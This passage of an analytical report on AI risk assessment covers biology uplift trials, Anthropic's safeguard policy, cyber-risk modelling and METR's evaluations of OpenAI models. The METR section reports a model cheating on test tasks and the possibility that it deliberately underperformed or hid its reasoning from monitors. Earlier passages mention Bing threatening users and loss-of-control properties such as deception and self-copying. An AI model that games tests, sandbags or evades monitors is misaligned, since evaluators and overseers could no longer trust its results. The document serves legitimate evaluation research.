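The results showed signs of a smaller effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The effect was much clearer on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts.

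The upper limit of 2.62 is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable. The two are only loosely comparable, because the first figure describes a typical laboratory task and the second a whole route to a weapon. Still, Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, and the result suggests that its ASL-3 safeguards may have been unnecessary against novices. Nobody could have known this when the model was released in May 2025, because the trial began in late June and its results came out nine months after the release.

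The trial also did not test much of what a developer would want to know. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Many were poor at getting help from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. No experts took part, though a trained biologist is better able to spot a model's mistakes and decide what to ask next. The result applies to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

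One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), said that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposed a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than 4% of what a year of safeguards costs in the invented example above. He thought that a shortage of skilled staff limited such trials more than money did, since this one had taken four people more than a year.

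### The rule in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the main change as the removal of an implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. Policies that depend on whether a developer can rule out a risk generally have this weakness when the developer is also the judge.

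Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards when it rewrote its safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. The upper one covers models that could stand in for the few world-class specialists needed to develop new types. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

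The company now acts as though its models meet the lower threshold, while stating significant uncertainty about the actual risk. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment, describes the lower threshold as "likely crossed" and the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". These judgements are compatible because the first is about *q*, while the second also depends on *r* and on how well the safeguards work. But a reader who sees only the second might mistake it for a finding that the model cannot help.

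When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it no longer had to base its decision on uncertainty about the risk. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's own assessments showed the model could give a malicious user significant help. Anthropic launched the model but blocked it from answering almost all biology questions, which went to a less capable model instead. It wrote that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a narrower classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Users can now ask about lab results and symptoms, but the model is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

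### Who has to prove what

These were voluntary decisions. People disagree more about whether a government should impose a similar default on every developer. That disagreement peaked in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the approach to AI must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

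A serious argument for this position is that, without data, a regulator can justify almost any rule by choosing a large enough *r*. Similarly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of catastrophic AI risk because no past data exist to calibrate them. The novice trial is another reason to be careful with expert opinion. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

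Casper and colleagues (2025) answer this position in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a high standard of proof leads people to neglect some risks because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a record of past successes can hide the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the method used for surgical complications, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

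Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and they note that recent statements about AI sound similar. But the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor was discounting existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons does not exist yet.

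The stronger part of their case is the distinction between substantive rules, which restrict what a company may do, and process rules, which require it to find things out and disclose them. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues grant that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, since a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get that proof. This narrows the dispute, because a legislator who doubts that AI helps novices build weapons could still require developers to pay for trials to test whether it does.

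Even a well-funded search may not produce strong evidence about some hazards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could let an AI system escape its developers' control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered it fully and applied to real use. The paper graded the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

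No study in the review did well on the last test, which was whether its findings carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic experiment would itself be irresponsible. A rule that required waiting for such an experiment would mean waiting indefinitely. They conclude that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm justifies a structured search for more evidence, not dismissal or short-term alarm. The grades depend partly on judgement. For situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), the result ranged from "highly implausible" under stricter scoring to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. The models in the studies also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

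### What precaution costs

Nobody can rule out every harm, so a policy of blocking anything that might cause harm would block almost everything. It would also be inconsistent, because blocking a model has unmeasured harms too. A biologist whom Fable 5 turns away may take longer to find a treatment, and no test puts an upper limit on that loss either. Ord and colleagues answered a similar objection, about dropping a pencil, by asking for a plausible mechanism for the harm. This requirement excludes absurd cases, but it does not help with biology, where the same knowledge is useful to both vaccine makers and attackers.

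One reply is to make the safeguard proportionate. The less a safeguard costs, the lower the probability at which it is worth having. If blocking nearly all of biology cost $500 million a year in the invented example, the threshold would be 1%. A classifier that stopped the same attacks for $50 million would bring it back to 0.1%. Narrowing a safeguard can therefore strengthen the case for keeping it, if the narrower version still catches the dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked this condition for Fable 5. The same arithmetic may explain why the ASL-3 safeguards outlasted the implied promise to pause, since pausing would have cost the company far more.

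Another option is to give the safeguard an expiry date. In 2025 Anthropic named a condition for removing the ASL-3 safeguards but no date by which it had to decide. With a date, somebody must justify renewing the safeguard, so a temporary measure is less likely to become permanent through neglect. But if the tests are still inconclusive by then, an automatic lapse would remove the safeguard without evidence that this is safe. It would be better to require the developer, at each renewal, to show what it has done to reduce the uncertainty since the last decision. Trials every six months would suit such a schedule.

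Under the METR proposal, operating at a somewhat higher risk between trials may be tolerable if misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards once a trial finds a problem. Those safeguards must already exist by then, and classifiers of this kind probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies, so it needs the evidence before release.

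## Models of AI-enabled cyber attack: which unknowns move the estimate

Biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a good estimate of how often a capable AI model would lead to one. Cyber crime is common enough to leave records, which makes the harm from AI misuse easier to estimate. In December 2025 a team led by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for doing so. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team argues that developers add safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold but never estimate the harm itself, so developers can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

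### From a test score to a yearly loss

The method begins with scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team's categories allow 560 combinations, and it kept nine, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. It favoured attacks that are already common and included only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

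Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attacker has to complete every step, such as entering a network, spreading through it and locking the files, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, as in the reactor studies' event trees. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

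The most fully documented model covers ransomware gangs that attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, the best guesses are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, which multiply to $102 million of damage a year.

Most of these inputs are built from several guesses. To count the gangs, the team assumed that 700 criminal groups and individuals rent ransomware from its makers, and that 200 of these are groups of about ten people. It then kept the 40% that might attack firms of this size, the 40% of those that both lock and steal data, and the 29% of those that break in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. As a check, the team scaled the model's ransom payments up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with a published figure of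 $813 million for 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is the victims' recovery costs, which the check doesn't cover.

The next step is to estimate what AI adds. The team chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench uses hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. The team then asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could do every task up to a certain difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, gave estimates for the ransomware model. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then estimated again after a group discussion. One model required 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other eight models the team used simulated experts, copies of Claude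 Sonnet 4.5 prompted with five different professional backgrounds.

Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. For example, the team conceded that neither of its two benchmarks was a good fit for ransom negotiations, and it used Cybench because that benchmark includes tasks on encryption.

The team linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here the chance of completing a step depends on the benchmark score and on success at the step before. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs. In each run, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

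### A range two hundred times wide

With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario ranged from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200, with a most likely value of $103 million. For an AI that could do every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million. The best models of October 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Models have improved a great deal since, so the second estimate may be more relevant now.

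The small difference between the $103 million and the $102 million for gangs without AI doesn't show that AI adds nothing, because the first figure is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. Murray and colleagues compared averages with averages and found that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur invoice fraud. They had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to matter, so this result is not evidence about cyber crime in general.

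In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell for two reasons. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of 2025 would get in the way of skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones the team had set for attackers without AI, which removed some very high values and pulled the average down.

Simulated and human experts can be compared only on the ransomware model. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight models rely on simulated experts, whose estimates were low in the only comparison available. The team advises against using the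 exact numbers for decisions yet, and offers them as a starting point for criticism.

### Varying one input, then two

A smaller model makes it easier to see which unknowns matter. An AI company expects criminals to make 100 attempts a year to misuse its model for an attack. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victims $5 million:

100 × 2% × $5 million = $10 million a year

The company will tolerate an expected loss of $30 million, because it could prevent these attacks altogether for $30 million a year. One-way sensitivity analysis varies each input across its plausible range while holding the others at their central values.

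| Input | Range | Expected yearly loss | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 30 to 300 | $3 million to $30 million | 300 |
| Success rate | 0.5% to 8% | $2.5 million to $40 million | 6% |
| Loss per success | $1 million to $25 million | $2 million to $50 million | $15 million |

Each switch point is three times the central value, because the tolerance is three times the estimate. The success rate and the loss per success can both cross their switch points. The number of attempts reaches its switch point only at the top of its range, so a company that stopped here might decide not to study that number further.

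Changing two inputs together shows why that would be wrong. If attempts rise to 200, the switch point falls from 6% to 3% for the success rate and from $15 million to $7.5 million for the loss per success. With attempts at 100, a success rate of 4% and a loss per success of $8 million are each well below their original switch points, but together they give a total loss of $32 million. If the true value of each input is 45% above its central value, the true loss is about three times the estimate and just over the tolerance. A one-way table therefore understates the danger whenever the inputs multiply.

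The same exercise works on the published ransomware inputs. With the other inputs held fixed, varying the number of gangs from 1 to 40 moves the $102 million estimate between $10 million and $410 million. Varying attempts per gang from 75 to 500 moves it between $38 million and $256 million, and varying damage per attack from $350,000 to $1.9 million moves it between $45 million and $243 million. Of these three inputs, the number of gangs of this kind has the largest effect, and no AI benchmark can measure it.

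### Variance and decisions

One-way ranges also ignore how likely each value is. If analysts can defend a probability distribution for every input, they can calculate how much of the spread in the result each one causes. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and X is one input. E[Y|X] is the average result when X is fixed and the other inputs vary. The numerator is the variance of that average as X changes, and the index is that variance as a share of the total variance of Y.

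To keep the arithmetic short, let each input independently take one of two equally likely values: 50 or 150 attempts, a success rate of 1% or 3%, and a loss of $1 million or $9 million. The averages are still 100, 2% and $5 million. The eight equally likely results, in millions of dollars, are 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 13.5, 13.5 and 40.5. Their mean is 10 and their variance is 156.25.

If the loss per success is $1 million, the average result is $2 million, and if it is $9 million, the average is $18 million. The variance of 2 and 18 is 64, so the Sobol index for the loss per success is 64/156.25, or 41%. The number of attempts and the success rate each have an index of 16%. The three indices add up to 73%, and the remaining 27% comes from interactions, because a high value of one input raises the result more when the others are high too.

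The loss per success has by far the largest index, so it looks like the thing to study. Whether a study is worth paying for depends on the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[max U] − max E[U]

U is the payoff from an option, here a cost with a minus sign. The first term is the average payoff if the company learns the true inputs and then picks the best option. The second is the payoff from the option that looks best now, which is to leave the attacks unprevented at an expected cost of $10 million. If the company knew all three inputs, it would change its choice only in the $40.5 million case, where paying $30 million for prevention saves $10.5 million. That case has a one-in-eight chance, so perfect information is worth about $1.3 million a year.

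But learning the loss per success alone could not change the company's choice. Even if it turns out to be $9 million, the expected yearly loss is $18 million, and the company still would not pay for prevention. The same is true of learning either of the other inputs alone. Any two together can raise the estimate to $27 million at most, so the company would have to learn all three before its choice could change.

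If the company already knows that there will be 100 attempts, the loss per success causes 61% of the variance, yet no result can exceed $27 million. Variance reflects movement anywhere in the range, but a decision changes only where the result crosses the threshold. An unknown can also change a decision without contributing to the variance of the current loss. Suppose the company could buy a filter for $6 million a year that is equally likely to stop 75% or 25% of the attacks. How well the filter works has no effect on the variance of the loss without it, but it determines whether the filter is worth buying. On average the filter would save $5 million, so the company should not buy it without knowing more. If a perfect test showed that the filter stopped 75%, buying it would save $7.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than its price. The test has a 50% chance of showing this, so it is worth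 $0.75 million a year.

For their nine models, Murray and colleagues used a related measure, Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution, not just its variance, changes when one factor becomes known. They found that the four factors contribute similar amounts of uncertainty and that no single one explains the spread, so learning the value of any one would probably leave most of the range in place. They also examined which factor accounts for the rise in risk from AI. The answer varied across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

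The method paper proposes using such results to choose experiments with a high value of information, for example by finding the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimate. This is a sensible first filter, but value of information in the strict sense also requires a decision and a threshold, as the small model shows.

### Why the median can fall while the mean stays the same

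The eight results have a mean of $10 million, the same as the original estimate, but their median is $4.5 million. So a company that replaced its point estimates with distributions could report that the typical estimate had fallen by more than half, although it had learned nothing new. The 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* made a similar argument about AI catastrophe, where forecasters also multiply the probabilities of several steps. When distributions replace single figures, most combinations of plausible inputs give a lower risk than the product of the averages.

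The mean stays the same because, when inputs are independent, the mean of a product is the product of the means. The median falls because a few high results pull the mean up; in the example, the single result of $40.5 million accounts for half of the mean. For a company that pays for prevention when the expected loss is large enough, the mean is what matters, and a low median is no reason to relax. But the low median does show that most plausible scenarios are fairly safe, which is a reason to find out which scenario is the real one.

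If the original figures were medians instead of means, replacing them with distributions would leave the median result near $10 million but raise the mean. With lognormal (skewed) distributions, and the table's ranges as 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about $28 million, just under the tolerance. An analyst therefore has to ask what an expert's best guess represents. Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode, the single most likely value, because experts tend to report that.

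Their ransomware results show how much difference this makes. With the AI of October 2025, multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps up to the locking of files gives a success rate of about 11%, or just under 4% if the victim must also pay. The simulation's most likely success rate for the whole attack was 1.6%. A step with a best guess of 66% could be as low as 18% but can't go above 100%, and one low value can greatly reduce the product. By contrast, the human experts' distribution for the total loss had such a long upper tail that its mean lay above the 75th percentile.

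### Choosing when no distribution is defensible

Sobol indices and EVPI both need probabilities for the inputs. For an input such as the number of criminals who will misuse next year's AI model, those probabilities may be little better than guesses. Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation for long-term policy problems, starts from the options instead. Analysts run the risk model across many combinations of inputs without assigning a probability to each, record where each option fails, and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them.

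In the small model, doing nothing fails wherever the product exceeds $30 million. A filter that reliably stops three quarters of the attacks raises that limit to $120 million. It keeps the loss within the tolerance when any one input is at the top of its range, or when attempts and the success rate both are. It fails when each success costs $25 million and there are also more than 240 attempts or a success rate above 4.8%. If the company could also limit the loss per success to $5 million, perhaps by helping likely victims keep separate backups, the two measures together would keep the loss within the tolerance at every point in the table.

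This method gives the extreme combinations in the table as much weight as the central ones, so a company could spend heavily to protect itself against one that is close to impossible. The ranges are still chosen by judgement, and an option that is robust within them may fail just outside.

Older industries often combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found this mix in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. The paper calls for the same mix in AI, but points out that firm guarantees are very hard to give because developers train their models rather than design them part by part.

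### What varying the inputs leaves out

A sensitivity analysis can vary only what is in the model. When several routes lead to the same outcome, modellers can add a "leak" term for the routes they have not listed. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, while accepting that they had not covered every route. The company with the small model can at least do the same subtraction as the reactor operator whose study left out fire. A missing type of attack changes the company's decision if it adds more than $20 million a year.

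A more systematic search can help find missing routes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wisakanto and others adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system, and give each risk a broad band instead of an exact probability. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

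Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound above the tolerance justifies a safeguard, but one below it does not justify a release, because the true risk could still be above the tolerance. The nine cyber models leave out new kinds of attack, which makes their estimates too low, but they also assume that attackers can get past every safeguard on the AI and that defenders do not improve, which makes the estimates too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so these estimates cannot be treated as lower bounds.

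The ranges may also be too narrow. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's ought to be less certain, but among the nine human experts the correlation between distance from the others and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. The experts were also estimating averages, and people find it hard to intuit how much a rare disaster adds to an average. In the small model, suppose one success in a thousand costs $10 billion. This adds $10 million to the average loss per success and raises it to $15 million, the switch point. With two successes a year, such a disaster would happen about once in 500 years, so the company's records would almost certainly not include one.

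The inputs may also be correlated. An AI model that makes attacks more likely to succeed will probably attract more attackers too. If the three inputs in the two-value example are always all high or all low, the loss is either $40.5 million or $0.5 million. The expected loss doubles to $20.5 million, and the chance of exceeding the tolerance rises from one in eight to one in two. The value of learning a single input rises from zero to $5.25 million a year, because learning one now means learning all three. Each input also has a Sobol index of 100%, so the indices no longer divide the variance among the inputs.

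Murray and colleagues deal with part of this. Each run of the simulation uses one expert's figures throughout, and every step depends on the one before. But the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations instead would take a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45. Each correlation is another uncertain number, so estimating them all may add more doubt than it removes.

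If an AI hides its abilities during testing, or the testers do not try hard enough to bring them out, the benchmark scores will be too low, and so will the estimates from all nine risk models. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a larger set of risk models, the probability of this would matter more than any other input. This probability resembles the flawed-argument term in the particle collider case, since refining the other numbers does little to reduce it.

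A more basic problem raised at the workshop is that nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. With so little data, small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusions. Some participants doubted that detailed models are worth building on such evidence. According to Murray and colleagues, smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help, but they can exclude attack routes that an expert would have allowed for in one overall judgement.

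Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly loss but rank two safeguards in the same order by how much of it they prevent. That shared ranking may be all the company needs to decide where to spend a fixed budget. It does not help much in deciding whether the AI is safe enough to release, because that depends on the size of the loss.

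### Putting a price on disasters nobody has seen

None of these methods can estimate the risk of a scenario that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing process for producing such scenarios and estimating their risk. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed accounts of new disasters, which moves them from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each could happen and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The cycle repeats as the writers and underwriters learn from each other's work.

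There is a precedent in US terrorism insurance. A government programme gives insurers hypothetical attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta with the day and wind specified, and asks how much they would have to pay. The insurers cannot look up past claims for such an event, but they know which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

In its simplest form, the underwriters' calculation multiplies an event's yearly frequency by its average cost. If the writers came up with an AI-enabled attack that the small model left out, and the underwriters expected it once in 200 years at a cost of $2 billion, it would add $10 million a year. That would double the total to $20 million, which is still within the tolerance. A second scenario of the same size would use up the rest of the margin.

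Carpenter and colleagues argue that the writers should be independent of the underwriters and that their accounts should be detailed about causes and possible countermeasures. They expect the process to reduce complacency but also to restrain exaggerated fears, because the writers have to turn a vague dread into a specific chain of events that somebody can assess. However, every added detail makes a story less probable, even if it makes it more convincing. The chance of that exact bomb in Atlanta on that exact day is practically zero, so underwriters would have to price the whole class of similar events and use the story only to estimate the damage. For AI, they would also have less information than terrorism insurers do, since nobody has a comparable list of what is exposed.

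It is also hard to know when to stop writing scenarios. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a company could try something similar with two teams of writers. If each team writes 20 scenarios and 16 of them match, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25, of which the teams have found 24. If only 4 match, the estimated total is 100, of which they have found 36. But both teams will have read the same papers and seen the same films, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimated number of missing scenarios will be too low.

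## METR's tests of OpenAI models: listed assumptions and an unstable measurement

Test scores that understate an AI's abilities are also a problem for the evaluation group METR, which has assessed whether OpenAI's models could lead to a catastrophe. In 2025 it began asking OpenAI to vouch for facts that METR could not check. In June 2026 its main measurement produced three very different results for the same model.

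In its 2025 reports on OpenAI models, METR looked mainly at two dangers. One is that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise sets off a runaway increase in AI abilities. The other, "rogue replication", is that an AI system acquires the money and computers it needs to run independently, and keeps them when people try to shut it down. METR treats both as precursors to an AI takeover, and thinks the overall risk of one is probably low if a model is far from being able to do either.

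### From a time horizon to a risk judgement

METR's main measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it as a way to express AI abilities in human terms. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, mostly by timing them, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, which we can write as

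P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released that November, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about half an hour. A curve through its 50% and 80% points gives it about a 16% chance on a 20-hour task.

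To judge risk from a horizon, METR checked that the new model fitted the trend of earlier ones, projected that trend six months ahead, and compared the result with what each danger would require. For the projection, it resampled its data many times, each time drawing a starting horizon and a growth rate. It also assumed that OpenAI might already have had a model this capable for 60 days. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. For comparison, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would reach about nine hours in seven months if it doubled every four months, the faster of two trends in METR's data. METR thought most reasonable methods would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for either danger.

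METR's argument about AI research depends on how much time people spend checking. If reading and correcting the AI's code takes a tenth as long as writing it would have, the work can go at most ten times faster. If checking takes a fifth as long, the limit is five times. A tenfold speed-up therefore needs AI that works almost without supervision, and a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half of its 20-hour tasks. Rogue replication would need even more reliability, because people would be trying to stop it. METR also pointed out that AI agents do worse in messy real settings than on its test tasks. Models that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

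The forecast about research looks sound so far. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far from a tenfold speedup, although this estimate is for a different company and a slightly different quantity.

However, METR did not give a switch point, meaning the time horizon that would have changed its conclusion. It judged 20 hours acceptable but did not say whether 40 or 100 hours would be.

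The GPT-5 report had a different weakness, a nearly circular forecast. METR had concluded that further "incremental" development was unlikely to bring about either danger, but it defined incremental as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5. It therefore assumed the size of the improvement that a forecast is supposed to predict. METR acknowledged this in November and switched to forecasting over calendar time. METR did not assess GPT-5's biological risk, which OpenAI was already treating as high.

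### Was the model better than its score?

Before relying on the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, METR checked whether it could be much too low because the model needed more computing effort or different software around it. METR allowed 32 million tokens (units of text) per attempt, and results improved only modestly beyond 5 million. OpenAI's Codex tool seemed to do worse than METR's software, with a horizon below an hour, although METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks.

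METR's staff reviewed failed attempts and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving these out raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. This correction is biased upwards because nobody looked for faults that had helped the model succeed. The model also cheated in some attempts, which METR scored as failures. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and staff confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting these as successes instead raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

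Each correction looks small next to the confidence interval. METR also applied both together and got 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. It wrote that this "still seems far from concerning". But this starting point is nearly twice the original, and if the projection grows in proportion, it rises from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 26 hours, above the 20 hours METR had defended. METR's conclusion was probably still right, because it also rested on unreliability in real settings, but the published margin was smaller than the separate corrections suggest.

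The hardest possibility to exclude was that the model had recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. METR ran a monitor over 51 records of the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged seven, but on review all were false alarms. Staff read another 30 records and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. In earlier trials the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If we use that as the detection probability, the 3/(nd) formula gives an upper bound of about 7% on the share of such records in which the model planned to underperform. However, the bound applies only to plans that the model writes down. METR expected that the model could easily tell it was being tested, and described its evidence on this point as weak.

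Other results give a better argument that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not hiding a large jump in ability. It scored only mildly above GPT-5 on other benchmarks, including one that METR thought resembled the model's own training tasks, as OpenAI's developers expected from the amount of training. To hide a large jump, the model would have had to underperform on all these tests by about the right amount. METR also gave the model two programming projects that METR estimated would take a person more than 20 hours each. The model failed all five attempts at each, counting those by an early version. Even if the attempts are independent, ten failures rule out only a success rate above about 26%, so they are modest support.

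### Facts that only OpenAI could supply

Several of these checks depend on how OpenAI trained and used the model, which METR could not observe. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary that lists each key assumption beside OpenAI's assertion about it. The last column of the table below adds what follows if the assertion is false.

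| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | If the assertion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide information or mislead the test | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The horizon may be too low, and clean reasoning records are weak evidence |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming or tampering | Its abilities fit the increase in training; OpenAI has no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor | Experience with earlier models is a poor guide to this one |
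| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts them, and has shared any method known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff may get much more out of the model than METR did |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, or give it security-critical tasks without some human oversight | The model could do harm without reaching either precursor |
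| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The limit may be too low, and outsiders cannot tell by how much |

METR wrote that it had not verified these statements and was assuming them to be true. Listing them improves on an ordinary test report, which relies on the same assumptions without stating them. Unlike a full missing-evidence register, the table does not include a range for each unknown or an estimate of how wrong a statement would have to be to change the risk judgement.

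Several of the assertions are also narrower than the assumptions they support. OpenAI could truthfully say it knew of no contradicting evidence if it had not looked for any. An assertion is evidence only to the extent that OpenAI would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Written answers to specific questions provide some evidence because, to hide a problem, someone at the company would have to put their name to a false statement or decline to answer. But METR sent the checklist on 5 November 2025, received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November and shared a draft report on 14 November, which left little time for follow-up.

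The assumptions could also fail together. If OpenAI's training had taught the model to conceal its reasoning, the model would have been better able to underperform and METR would have been less able to notice. As with the cables at Browns Ferry, one fault would weaken two protections. The comparison with other benchmarks depends less on the reasoning records, so it offers some protection against this.

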